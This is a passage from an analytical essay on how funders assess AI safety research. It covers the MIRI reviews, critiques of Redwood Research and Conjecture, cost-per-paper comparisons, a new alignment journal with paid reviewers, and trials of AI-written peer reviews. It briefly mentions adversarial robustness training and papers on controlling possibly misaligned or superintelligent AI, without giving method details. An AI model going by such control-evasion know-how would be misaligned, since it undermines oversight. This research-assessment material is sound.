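| Logical induction | Not yet written up | 0 | Not reported separately |

Daniel Dewey, who handled AI risk for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI considered these problems important. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

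Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. It was also the only one of the five already published in conference proceedings, so a funder who looked only at publication venues would have picked the same paper. One match among five results is weak evidence for that method, but checking venues takes almost no effort, whereas the review took months of expert attention.

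Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how much work the papers represented. It summarised their answer as what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and said a supervised student would have done substantially better. This estimate expresses a judgement of quality as a rate of output, but it covers only the reviewed results, which MIRI had chosen under the funder's constraints, and not everything its researchers did in that time.

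The advisers also doubted that the research was relevant. They agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy rejected the larger grant and gave MIRI $500,000. It thought it could justify any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and it gave something mainly because it doubted its own assessment. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI, perhaps because he understood the work better.

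Several of the other reasons had little to do with the five results. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few people were paying attention. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and had begun a second research programme, closer to machine learning, which the reviewers had not assessed in depth. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

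The size of the grant was therefore a poor indicator of research quality. Open Philanthropy said that $500,000 was similar to what it expected to give strong academic groups, but that it did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs. It would be a mistake to cite the grant as an endorsement of the papers, or to treat the verdict on the papers as the funder's view of MIRI as a whole.

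### Soares's predictions

MIRI had warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed. Nate Soares, then its head, estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think "Asymptotic Convergence" good on its own, and a 20% chance for "Inductive Coherence". He still called the reviews "a very valuable record of experts' responses" in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

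Soares's predictions are more credible because he made them in advance, but if they were right, the reviews are also weaker evidence about the research. Suppose a donor thinks MIRI's research is equally likely to be valuable or weak, and that weak research would fail to impress reviewers 97% of the time. If Soares was right that "Asymptotic Convergence" had a 92% chance of failing to impress them even if the research was valuable, the donor's estimate that it is valuable should fall only from 50% to 49% when they are unimpressed. His prediction for "Inductive Coherence" implies a fall to 45%. A donor who instead believes that valuable research would impress reviewers half the time should lower the estimate to 34%.

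The dispute was therefore mostly about whether a capable outsider would recognize good research of this kind. Gregory Lewis, who questioned MIRI about the review in an online discussion, thought so. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Lewis struggled to imagine reviewers who would give it a fairer hearing. If even they could not see the value of the research, Lewis wrote, MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

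Soares accepted some of the blame. He had expected a gap in understanding with most of the advisers, but was surprised by how large it was with Dewey. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary of his understanding so far, which revealed many misunderstandings. When Dewey asked which specific failures in future AI systems the research would prevent, Soares tried to answer. He later thought he should have explained that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way.

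### Which papers to review

Lewis also could not understand why MIRI had submitted papers that its head expected to disappoint. Doubts about the technical quality of MIRI's work were common, so Lewis would have submitted whatever looked best by academic standards.

According to Soares, MIRI had originally sent what it considered its four most important results of 2015. One was that two natural approaches to mathematical uncertainty were incompatible. "Inductive Coherence" described one approach and "Asymptotic Convergence" described the other. The proofs were fairly easy, and MIRI finished the one in "Asymptotic Convergence" in less than a week. Soares argued that the difficult step was noticing the conflict, which later helped lead to logical induction. Reviewers who received the papers separately mostly judged how hard the proofs were.

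MIRI had also submitted "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted. MIRI regarded it as the only one of its submissions written for an academic audience. Open Philanthropy left the paper out because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. Soares said that if the aim had been to show technical skill, he might have chosen this paper and one by Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, instead of the two preprints.

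Soares attributed the episode to an honest misunderstanding. He had warned that outside reviewers would dislike the preprints, meaning that the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's abilities. Open Philanthropy's staff took him to mean that the outside reviews would be uninformative but that their own advisers' reviews would still be useful. MIRI was therefore surprised when the grant decision gave significant weight to the advisers' reviews, and Open Philanthropy's staff had not expected MIRI to be surprised.

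Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) lets outsiders check some of this. It includes every outside review of the three completed papers, and the internal reviews by advisers who agreed to publication. Donors rarely get this much information about the reasons for a funder's decision.

Judging by later events, the 2016 review was right about relevance. Companies built today's most capable systems with deep learning, and MIRI's theorems have played no visible part in how they train them. But the review could hardly assess logical induction, the most important of the five results. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews, but no outside expert did, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Within about a year, the funder had changed its mind because of this result.

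### One review and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had intended to wait longer before reconsidering, but a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer cared about AI safety and was considered outstanding in machine learning, including by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

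Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a large grant based on one review alone. It saw the review as adding to the case it had made in 2016, and its advisers remained sceptical on balance. But it now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

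A philosopher of science objected to this in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The 2017 grant was more than seven times the size of the first, but the public explanation was much shorter, and nobody outside Open Philanthropy could examine the reviewer's reasoning. When the philosopher asked for details, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on that reasoning but did not have permission to share it or name the reviewer.

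The philosopher wanted a panel of experts to assess whether MIRI's methods suited its aims, and wanted applicants to show their competence, partly through their publications. "Logical Induction" had not appeared in a journal, and the philosopher had found no MIRI papers in conference proceedings for 2017. The philosopher had missed the conference version of "Logical Induction", which appeared that year under a different title. Even a careful critic can therefore undercount a small organisation's papers, but this mistake does not weaken the objection to secrecy.

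One enthusiastic review is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the funder asked. If each of ten experts had a 10% chance of loving an ordinary paper, the chance that at least one would love it is 65%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people had assessed logical induction. Still, a funder looking for rare successes might reasonably care more about one outstanding researcher's enthusiasm than about lukewarm approval from five. Other donors would have found that researcher's judgement more useful if they could have read the arguments behind it.

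The reviewer was right that logical induction was a substantial piece of work, and peer reviewers at a specialist conference accepted it. But the grant paid for MIRI's next three years of research, and the new directions MIRI pursued in private largely failed, which the reviewer could not have predicted from a finished paper.

### A lost bet and a benchmark

During the 2016 discussion, Lewis bet Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI would not be more favourable. The money would go to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis conceded after the 2017 grant, and Shulman gave the money to MIRI. Lewis took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better than expected.

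The bet gave both sides a reason to be honest about what they expected, and it had a clear result. But it was a bet on a funder's opinion, so Shulman could have won by correctly predicting that Open Philanthropy would become more generous, even if MIRI's research had stayed the same.

Lewis had also checked whether MIRI published unusually little. A rough comparison with other researchers, such as computer scientists in Norway, suggested a normal rate of about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year. MIRI's output of peer-reviewed technical work seemed about average. Lewis expected that some groups did better, but would have been slightly more surprised to find such a group in AI safety.

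A group can therefore publish at a normal rate and still fail to impress the experts who read its papers. Soares counted ten papers on MIRI's main research programmes between January 2015 and March 2016, or eight a year. By Lewis's benchmark, a group of 8 to 16 people would publish that many. Soares's count is not strictly comparable with the benchmark because it includes papers that had not been peer reviewed. Still, it gives no sign that MIRI's researchers were idle, and the reviewers' complaint was about what the papers achieved.

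### Redwood's two conference papers

Redwood Research started in 2021 and runs experiments on neural networks, so a shortage of suitable reviewers could not explain its publication record. In March 2023 a group of anonymous critics, including two technical AI safety researchers, argued that it had produced too little for its funding. They said signing their names would be professionally unwise and that readers should not assume they were unbiased.

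By their count, Redwood had received just over $21 million, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy. About a third had paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organisations, which left roughly $14 million for its own work. Redwood had two papers at the main conferences, one at NeurIPS 2022 and one at ICLR 2023. Much of its other research was available only on the Alignment Forum, and some had never been shared outside the organisation.

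Besides the count, the critics considered the quality of the research. They admired the ICLR paper, which explained how a small language model performs a particular language task. But they considered two other interpretability papers equally impressive, one mainly by two independent researchers and the other by two PhD students. Some of their reviewers had seen Redwood's unpublished research and thought it was generally worse than the work it had released.

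They also thought Redwood had little reason to write for outsiders. One of the chief executives of Open Philanthropy, its main funder, sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in Redwood's office, so the funder could learn about the research without reading papers. The critics estimated that writing up a project takes only 10–20% of the total effort, whereas one defender of forum publishing feared that writing papers would halve output. They thought Redwood should at least turn its most important forum posts into preprints.

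### What a Redwood paper cost

Dividing Redwood's funding by its output gives a simple measure of efficiency, but the answer depends on what counts as output.

| Unit of output | Number | Share of $14 million |
|---|---|---|
| Main-conference papers | 2 | $7.0 million each |
| Research projects on Redwood's website | 6 | $2.3 million each |
| Person-years of research | 12–30 | $0.5–1.2 million each |

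The first two rows describe the same organisation at the same time, but the cost per output in one is three times that in the other. If a critic mistakenly included the money for the shared office, the cost per conference paper would rise to about $10.5 million. None of these figures is a true cost, because the $14 million is what funders had granted, not necessarily what Redwood had spent, and it also paid for training programmes. The six projects ranged from short forum posts to the two conference papers, so counting them equally is no more accurate than ignoring four of them.

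The person-years come from the critics' estimate that Redwood had 6 to 15 research staff over two years. At Lewis's rate, a group that size would publish at least six papers, and perhaps as many as 30. Two papers is clearly low, even allowing for the time a new organisation spends hiring and papers spend in review.

MIRI's technical papers cost about $0.2 million each, less than a tenth of what Redwood's projects cost. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, which implies about $2.1 million over the 15 months in which it produced ten papers. These papers needed little computing power, not all of them were peer-reviewed, and expert readers found several unimpressive. The difference in cost mostly reflects the difference between mathematics and machine learning, so it gives a donor little help in choosing between the two organisations.

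The critics preferred to compare Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. They wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding but did not produce 3.5 times as much. The ratio seems to include the money for the shared office. Without it, Redwood had about $7 million a year, or 2.3 times CHAI's funding. But only around half of CHAI's research staff worked on catastrophic risk. If half its money also went to that work, the ratio would be 4.7. The critics' claim about output was a judgement, since they gave no count of CHAI's papers.

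The critics conceded that Redwood looked better when compared by staff numbers, because its research team was about as large as the part of CHAI that worked on catastrophic risk. Much of the remaining difference was pay. They estimated that a junior or mid-level engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for a Berkeley PhD student. Whether the higher salaries were worth paying depends on whether Redwood could have found suitable people for less, which paper counts cannot show.

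The critics also compared Redwood with a larger group, Sergey Levine's robotics and machine learning laboratory at Berkeley, which published 30 papers in 2022. They considered five of these comparable in quality to Redwood's. The laboratory had 24 postdocs and graduate students, plus 29 part-time undergraduates. If only the postdocs and graduate students count, it published 1.25 papers per person, but only about 0.2 per person of that quality. This suggests that a general benchmark such as Lewis's is too demanding for an organisation that publishes only its best work. Redwood's rate was still lower than 0.2, at between 0.07 and 0.17 conference papers per person-year.

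### Steinhardt's objection

The critics' main example of wasted effort was Redwood's attempt to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt. Redwood repeatedly looked for inputs that made the system fail and trained it on them, hoping to make it extremely reliable. The system still failed on some randomly chosen examples. The critics called this predictable, since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect models from hostile inputs with little success.

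Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016 and later advised Redwood, worried that this way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on. After a project fails, it is easy to explain why it was bound to. People had advised against many of Steinhardt's most successful projects, and could have explained the failures the same way if those projects had failed. Steinhardt thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem but had been too slow to see that its approach was not working. In follow-up work that Steinhardt advised on, Redwood spent several months on a direction it should have been able to abandon after one or two.

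The critics agreed that the problem was worth studying and clarified their post. They still thought Redwood could have saved time by reading more earlier research and talking to specialists. Steinhardt partly agreed, since unfamiliarity with that research had caused some of the delay. His objection is a reason not to blame ambitious projects for failing, but reviewers can still question how long they took.

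This project also shows that a count of conference papers can mislead. Redwood fell well short of its goal, but NeurIPS accepted the paper, which made up half of Redwood's conference total. Steinhardt noted that the reviewers seemed to like the use of human judgement to define an injury, which Redwood had included almost arbitrarily. They seemed less interested in the project's main aim of making the system reliable against any input an attacker could think of.

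Other commenters questioned the comparisons with researchers outside Redwood. Neel Nanda, who had written one of the interpretability papers compared with Redwood's, called the comparison flattering but somewhat unfair. Nanda thought Redwood's work on "causal scrubbing", a way to test explanations of what a network is doing, was about as good as its ICLR paper and had influenced other laboratories. Redwood itself considered the causal scrubbing work more significant. That work had appeared only on the Alignment Forum, so it did not count toward the conference total.

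Another commenter thought that Redwood published a normal amount for the research it had done, and that publishing more without doing more research would only lower the standard. The critics accepted that this might be true of Redwood's total output. They recommended more firmly that Redwood present its best work in a form that other machine learning researchers would read.

### Redwood's reply and later record

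Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that its output was too low and attributed much of this to weak management and the wrong organisational structure. Thomas also pointed out that a third of the money had gone to the shared office. Redwood expected most of its value to come from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far, so its past record would understate what funders were paying for. This is a normal argument for investing in a young organisation, but funders cannot test it until later.

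Redwood has since had at least three more papers at the main conferences, one each at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, which more than doubled its total within about two years of the critique. Dividing the original $14 million by all five papers, to get $2.8 million each, would be misleading too, because the later work also used later funding.

The conference count correctly showed that Redwood had produced little by 2023, as Thomas admitted, but it was a poor predictor of how much Redwood would publish next. It also left out what Redwood had done for other organisations. A staff member at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, reported that Redwood's training programmes and other community work had been ARC Evals' largest source of new staff. Three employees and two people on work trials had arrived that way, and no publication count for Redwood would include their work.

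### Conjecture and the workshop standard

Later in 2023, the same group of critics assessed Conjecture, a company founded in London by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. It had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and had at least 22 staff. Conjecture published mainly on the Alignment Forum and had no peer-reviewed papers.

The critics thought it unfair to expect conference papers from Conjecture, which released small, frequent updates, so they used the standard of a workshop paper, which needs less novelty but must still contain some technical research of its own. They thought all of Conjecture's research combined would not have met that standard. They said that its posts often left assumptions unclear and selected favourable evidence, and that its staff sounded more confident than the results justified.

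The critics had no reviews of the work to cite, so they were predicting what reviewers would say. Workshops also judge papers one at a time, so it is unclear what it would mean for a collection of posts to fall short. The complaint makes more sense as one about rigour, because the critics named specific posts and explained what was missing from them.

"Simulators" described language models as systems that can imitate many characters or processes. The critics found the idea useful for newcomers but thought that most specialists already held similar views. Another post proposed that interpretability researchers analyse geometric regions called polytopes instead of individual neurons. The critics considered both posts exploratory, with unclear hypotheses and limited evidence.

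Conjecture had been at least as harsh about itself. Its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concluded that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" and described the practical value of the polytope research as negligible. "Simulators" had been popular, but experienced researchers had not found it helpful, so its popularity was better evidence of interest among forum readers than of new insight for specialists.

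The retrospective also describes how Conjecture spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, which it believed had slowed its progress. It decided to publish faster, even if some of the results were imperfect or "sometimes even stupid". The critics instead asked for internal review before publication. They found many of the posts hard to follow, so the effort to make the research understandable to funders evidently had not made it clear to these researchers.

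### The search for rare successes

A commenter who had never worked at Conjecture defended it as a search for rare, large successes. After the polytope project, researchers had started a short project about every two weeks, written up what they found and moved on if it did not look promising. Since the posts were preliminary by design, the commenter thought it unfair to complain that they fell short of academic standards, and argued that funders should instead ask whether the process was likely to find something important eventually. The commenter feared that judging early results too strictly would push everyone towards small, safe projects.

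Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that a funder cannot be obliged to support everyone who claims to be searching for rare successes, so someone has to give reasons to expect one from this particular team. The critics looked for such reasons in the founders' earlier research and found nothing comparable to Christiano's record before he started his own organisation. They also said that a good search should produce useful failures, such as careful negative results that can save other people from trying the same thing, rather than vague posts about untested ideas.

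They added that $10 million should have been enough to judge Conjecture by results. At $300,000 per person per year, it would pay for 33 person-years of research. But the defender believed that only about eight people had contributed to the public research, not all of them full-time. Over the 15 months between Conjecture's formation and the critique, that is at most ten person-years, less than a third of what the money could buy. Lewis's benchmark would still predict five to ten papers from ten person-years, so the absence of any peer-reviewed paper was notable.

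A lack of major successes is evidence against a team, but it doesn't settle whether the team is good. Suppose a good team has a 5% chance of a major success with each project and tries ten independent projects. It will have no success 60% of the time. A funder who began with a 50% belief that the team was good, and who assumes that a bad team never succeeds, should still put the chance at 37% after ten failures. If the team writes up its failures carefully, the funder can learn much more from those write-ups than from the number of failures.

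Conjecture's leaders refused to answer the critique point by point. They called it a "hit piece" that relied on outdated information and did not engage with their new research programme, but they agreed that their research output had been weak. The critics replied that Conjecture had released too little about the new programme for anyone to assess it.

The critics were right about much of the early work, which Conjecture itself had largely dismissed. Conjecture had also abandoned its first research programme, and many of its interpretability researchers had left. But the critics focused on posts that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in the autumn of 2022. That December, Conjecture researchers led by Lee Sharkey posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The critics listed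 this work but didn't assess it in detail.

The defender had already noticed that Conjecture's short posts on sparse autoencoders and a related method had led several independent researchers to change what they worked on. During 2023, Anthropic and an independent group that included Sharkey published larger studies using sparse autoencoders, and ICLR accepted the independent group's paper. The method became one of the most widely used in interpretability. Conjecture would still have had no peer-reviewed papers of its own to count, because the ICLR paper came from people working elsewhere.

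## Judging the work directly: paid review, published assessments and expert panels

In the disputes over MIRI, Redwood Research and Conjecture, outsiders learned most from specialists who had read the research and explained what they thought of it. Such assessments are rare, and many stay private. Several projects now try to produce more of them by paying reviewers and publishing their conclusions.

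### A journal for foundational work

Eight senior editors run the Alignment Journal. They include professors at MIT and Stanford and the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, formerly of MIRI. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician on OpenAI's safety team who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Advisers do not normally handle papers but can agree to hear complaints against editors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year.

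The journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value. Under its rules, authors must give each caveat as much prominence as it deserves, in the abstract if necessary. A result that is hard to reproduce loses credit twice, because reviewers have less reason to believe it and other researchers can do less with it. Insight doesn't require strict novelty, so a good synthesis of known results can qualify.

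This journal's editors reject many kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers. Besides benchmark papers, they reject tests of models' capabilities or tendencies that add nothing to theory, training techniques supported mainly by performance figures, and attacks and defences that do not engage with theory. They also reject position essays without strong technical or conceptual content, and surveys that only summarise. Red-teaming papers alone made up about a fifth of the conference safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, and the editors would reject many of them. Having no papers in this journal will therefore be no evidence against an organisation that tests models.

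The editors want negative results, such as counterexamples, refutations of published claims, and failed attempts to formalise an idea when the authors can explain the failure. Critics of Conjecture, which was searching for rare successes, wanted it to report failures of this kind.

The Alignment Journal at first accepted submissions only from invited authors, then announced on 22 October 2026 that it was open to everyone. At that time its website listed four papers under review and none published. Three are mathematical. They cover when a panel of possibly misaligned AI systems can safely approve another system's actions, when an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe, and whether capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings. The fourth criticises proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Together the papers needed nine reviewers and had three, and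 two papers had none. These figures are very early, but they fit the shortage of reviewers for theory. Until the journal has published a fair number of papers, nobody can say how well acceptance there tracks quality.

### Finding and paying reviewers

The Alignment Journal planned to announce each paper that passes the editors' first check and let researchers nominate themselves or others to review it. *SciPost Physics*, a successful newer journal, has a similar system. Authors can also suggest reviewers, though editors will usually invite at most one of those suggested. Editors also use language models to find candidates they might not know in neighbouring fields.

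A volunteer reviewer will probably read a paper more carefully than one assigned by a conference. But volunteers are also more likely to be the author's allies or rivals, so editors still have to choose among them.

Reviewers know who wrote the paper, because the founders think hiding the authors' names is hopeless when most papers are already online. Authors learn the reviewers' names only if the journal accepts the paper. A reviewer therefore risks embarrassment by approving weak work but not by unfairly blocking good work. The founders acknowledge this danger and, as a partial remedy, would let rejected authors publish the discussion.

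The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Their provisional schedule amounts to

payment = m(100 + 20p) + 100w + a,

where *p* is the number of pages without appendices, and *m* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. The reviewer gets an extra $100 for each of the *w* weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline. The last term, *a*, is $300 for the reviewer who also writes a public assessment of the paper, and zero for the others. A 20-page paper has a base rate of $500, which gives these payments:

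| Review of a 20-page paper | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on time | 500 | $500 |
| Standard, one week early | 500 + 100 | $600 |
| Excellent, two weeks early | 2 × 500 + 200 | $1,200 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with public assessment | 2 × 500 + 200 + 300 | $1,500 |

For a paper of this length, a reviewer can earn $500 for excellence but at most $400 for speed, so the payments reward care more than speed. The editor would probably decide which reviews are excellent, and reviewers may suspect that editors pay more for favourable reviews or reward their friends. The founders have considered letting reviewers rate one another's reports instead.

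Payment could also weaken other motives. In a study of Israeli day-care centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres began to fine them for it, apparently because the fine turned an obligation into a service they could buy. A researcher who reviews out of duty might start to ask whether $600 is worth a weekend. Most government staff and many foreign students cannot take the money. This affects many qualified people, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has more safety researchers than any other organisation in the 2025 survey. The journal would offer to give their fee to a charity, but its founders concede that this is a much weaker incentive.

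The founders think an average of about $3,000 a paper for review would be reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, mostly in salaries, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost.

### The ODYSSEY pilot

The founders tried a simpler version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's contributions and weaknesses. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, which implies that about half of the reviews earned the higher rate. With the reviewer abstract included, the cost came to about $850 a paper.

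Reviewers had to describe specific weaknesses in about 150 to 500 words, without giving an overall verdict. Daniel Alexander Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything. Demski asks when such an agent would trust itself enough not to rewrite its own decision procedure. Herrmann explains Demski's two main theorems, notes that they rely on strong assumptions and warns that readers who want new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". He thinks the more important contribution may be Demski's definition of a fair decision problem, one that penalises an agent only for its decisions. If decision theorists could agree on such a definition, they would have a better way to compare their theories.

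Another reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, assessed Aryeh Brill's mathematical model of how AI systems become more general as they grow. In Brill's model, a small system devotes all its capacity to specialised skills, but above a certain size, a system suddenly devotes much of its capacity to general ones. Saurous considers this jump the most important result but points out that nothing in the model learns. The paper also does not explain why the jump occurs or which parameter values are realistic.

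A list of accepted papers would give Demski and Brill one entry each. A funder with no training in either subject can learn from the reviewer abstracts that Demski's paper mainly clarifies a concept and that Brill's has a striking result whose connection to real systems is uncertain. The funder could then ask both authors better questions.

The founders picked these examples to show what the format can do, so the average abstract may be less informative. Authors can withdraw a paper if they and the reviewer cannot agree on the wording, which gives reviewers some reason to soften their criticism. The founders had expected arguments over wording but found very few, which could mean that the reviewers were either fair or gentle.

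The pilot cannot show whether payment improved the reviews, because every reviewer was eligible for it. When the founders described the pilot, they had not yet paid anyone or asked participants for feedback. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. Payment for the whole discussion might have sped up their replies, but the conference deadline could also explain the difference. The founders also did not ask two reviewers to write separate abstracts of the same paper, which might have shown whether any specialist would raise the caveats that Herrmann did.

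The journal now calls these assessments "review summaries" and promises one for every paper it publishes. It also plans awards, such as a paper of the year, to attract excellent work without setting a very high bar for acceptance. Because awards are easy to count, a busy funder may rely on them and skip the summaries. The founders recognise that editors would choose the winners by a process less open to appeal than ordinary review.

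### Objections to an earlier proposal

In 2021 an alignment researcher proposed a similar journal on the Alignment Forum, with editors from the main research groups. The researcher argued that papers such as "Logical Induction" were hard to place at conferences and that forum posts rarely received comments as deep as a good review. Most of the experienced people who replied opposed the idea.

Some doubted that reviewers would help. A physicist with several peer-reviewed papers could remember only one useful comment from a reviewer, about a typo in an equation. Another researcher thought that peer review was mainly quality control, and that the comments that advance a field are suggestions to combine ideas, which people are more likely to make in conversation. The proposer answered that alignment researchers did exchange detailed comments in private documents, but that newcomers without contacts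 got none and readers never saw them. The physicist later became more open to the idea that peer review could work if done well.

Others feared that a weak journal would damage the field. A journal can certify quality only if people respect it, and safety researchers already looked down on papers in a journal about artificial general intelligence. A new one might start with even less prestige. It could also separate alignment further from the rest of machine learning, and publishing there would help researchers less with university hiring committees. One critic recommended waiting one and a half to three years, until conferences were rejecting a lot of excellent safety papers and enough professors worked on safety to give a journal some standing.

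The second group of objections applies less to the Alignment Journal than to its predecessor. Its editors and advisers hold posts at well-known universities and laboratories. It also considers substantially extended versions of conference papers, so researchers can list the conference paper on a job application and still publish the longer version in the journal. It is still unknown whether conferences reject much excellent theory, because nobody has gone through the rejected papers.

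A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that safety researchers and their funders often choose a topic because academics neglect it. If a journal makes the topic respectable, academics will start working on it and the funders will have less reason to pay for it. Anyone who wants to support neglected work would then have to look outside the journal. Publication there is therefore weaker evidence of where money is most useful, though its reviewers can check a proof just as well.

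### Public evaluations without a journal

An organisation can also publish reviews without publishing the papers. The Unjournal commissions independent public evaluations of research that could inform important decisions, according to its *Research candidates for evaluation*. It covers economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy, including AI governance. Authors can still submit their papers to a journal. The Unjournal hopes to make such evaluations and ratings a standard part of research, and it offers prizes and recognition to authors who respond publicly to criticism.

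Evaluators write a report and rate the paper from 0 to 100 on several criteria, comparing it with other recent work in the area. Unlike a conference decision, each rating comes with a range that shows how uncertain the evaluator is. A funder who sees a rating of 70 with a range from 45 to 85 can tell that the evaluator liked the paper but would not be surprised to find it below average.

Each paper on the list of candidates has a separate score, also from 0 to 100, for how useful it would be to evaluate it. An important but badly flawed paper could score very high, so using this score to rank research quality would be a serious mistake. Visitors can hide existing scores until they have entered their own, so that earlier opinions do not influence them. A funder's panel could easily copy this useful safeguard.

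Most technical safety research falls outside the subjects The Unjournal covers. Its model could work for a safety nonprofit's policy reports, which have no obvious conference to submit to, and for forum posts if someone paid for the evaluations.

### Comparing human and AI reviewers

Reviewers' time is the main expense in all these schemes, so AI reviews would make them much cheaper. The Unjournal has tested five language models on papers that people had already evaluated. The Alignment Journal reports that The Unjournal has about 33 to 45 pairs of human and AI evaluations. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, gave overall ratings that agreed with a human's about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Smaller and older models did substantially worse.

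These results are preliminary, and the sample is too small for a precise estimate. If 40 pairs of ratings had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70, or from slight to strong agreement. Matching the level of agreement between human reviewers is also a modest achievement if they often disagree. And a model could predict the average reviewer's rating from a paper's topic and style without detecting an error in the paper's main argument.

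The AAAI conference ran a much larger trial for its 2026 meeting. It gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, for less than $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest leads in finding technical errors, raising points that nobody had considered and improving presentation. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things people would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their own evaluation. Its typical faults included nitpicking and poor judgement about whether a paper was new or important.

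This suggests that a funder could have a model check every submission for errors and save expert time for questions of insight and relevance. The AAAI system is already dated, so newer models may judge importance better. For now, the Alignment Journal expects to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, because otherwise they might all concentrate on the same points. AI can also help human reviewers by advising them privately. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system sent some reviewers suggestions on their drafts, and 27% of those reviewers made changes. People who compared the old and new versions without knowing which was which preferred the new one 89% of the time.

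### Whether panels can predict results

Funders have used expert panels for decades, and the best evidence about them comes from medicine. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score grant applications, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the research.

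Better scores were still associated with better results after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution. The panels had therefore learned something from the applications that publication records did not contain. This is the most encouraging finding for a funder considering whether to pay for expert review.

Panels seem to be much worse at choosing between good applications. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants from the same data that scored in the top 20%. Within that group, scores were poor predictors of a grant's productivity. When the agency can fund only about one application in ten, its panels have to choose between applications in this group.

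Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications for *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, and found no agreement between different reviewers' ratings of the same application. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing only strong applications. A panel might distinguish strong applications from hopeless ones quite reliably.

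These studies of results are partly circular. Li and Agha support expert panels by showing that the panels' scores correlate with later citations, while Traag and Waltman's study of British universities supports citation measures by showing that they agree with expert panels. If panels and citing researchers both prefer fashionable topics, the two will agree without either being right. A panel that recognised an important theorem twelve years before it was widely cited would seem to have been wrong for most of that time. Patents are a more independent check in medicine, but foundational safety research has nothing similar.

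Replication is a test that does not depend on citations. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. Participants also traded on the outcomes in prediction markets. The markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Averages from a simple survey were nearly as informative as market prices.

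Experts can judge moderately well from a paper whether its result is real, though the evidence for this comes only from experimental fields. Nobody has comparable evidence that experts can tell which ideas about alignment will turn out to matter. Open Philanthropy's panel on MIRI looks right about relevance so far, but that is only one case.

### What a funder gains and pays

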